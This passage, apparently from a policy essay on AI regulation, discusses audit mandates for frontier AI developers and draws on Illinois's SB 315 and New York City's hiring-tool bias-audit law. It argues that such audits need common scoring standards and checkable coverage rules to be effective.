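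Legislators can also require audits, as in Illinois's SB 315. This guarantees work for evaluators but does not by itself create a common standard. If auditors only have to confirm that each developer followed its own safety policy, each developer can pass a different test. Results would be easier to compare if the law specified a scoring rule and a reporting format, and let a technical body update the tasks.

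An audit requirement may achieve little without enforcement, as New York City's experience shows. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people to publish a yearly bias audit. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) found audit reports on the websites of only 18 of 391 employers. The law lets employers judge whether their tools are covered, so outsiders can't tell which of the others broke it. An audit law for frontier AI developers could avoid this problem by naming the developers it covers, or by using a threshold that outsiders can check, and by requiring all of them to publish a result.
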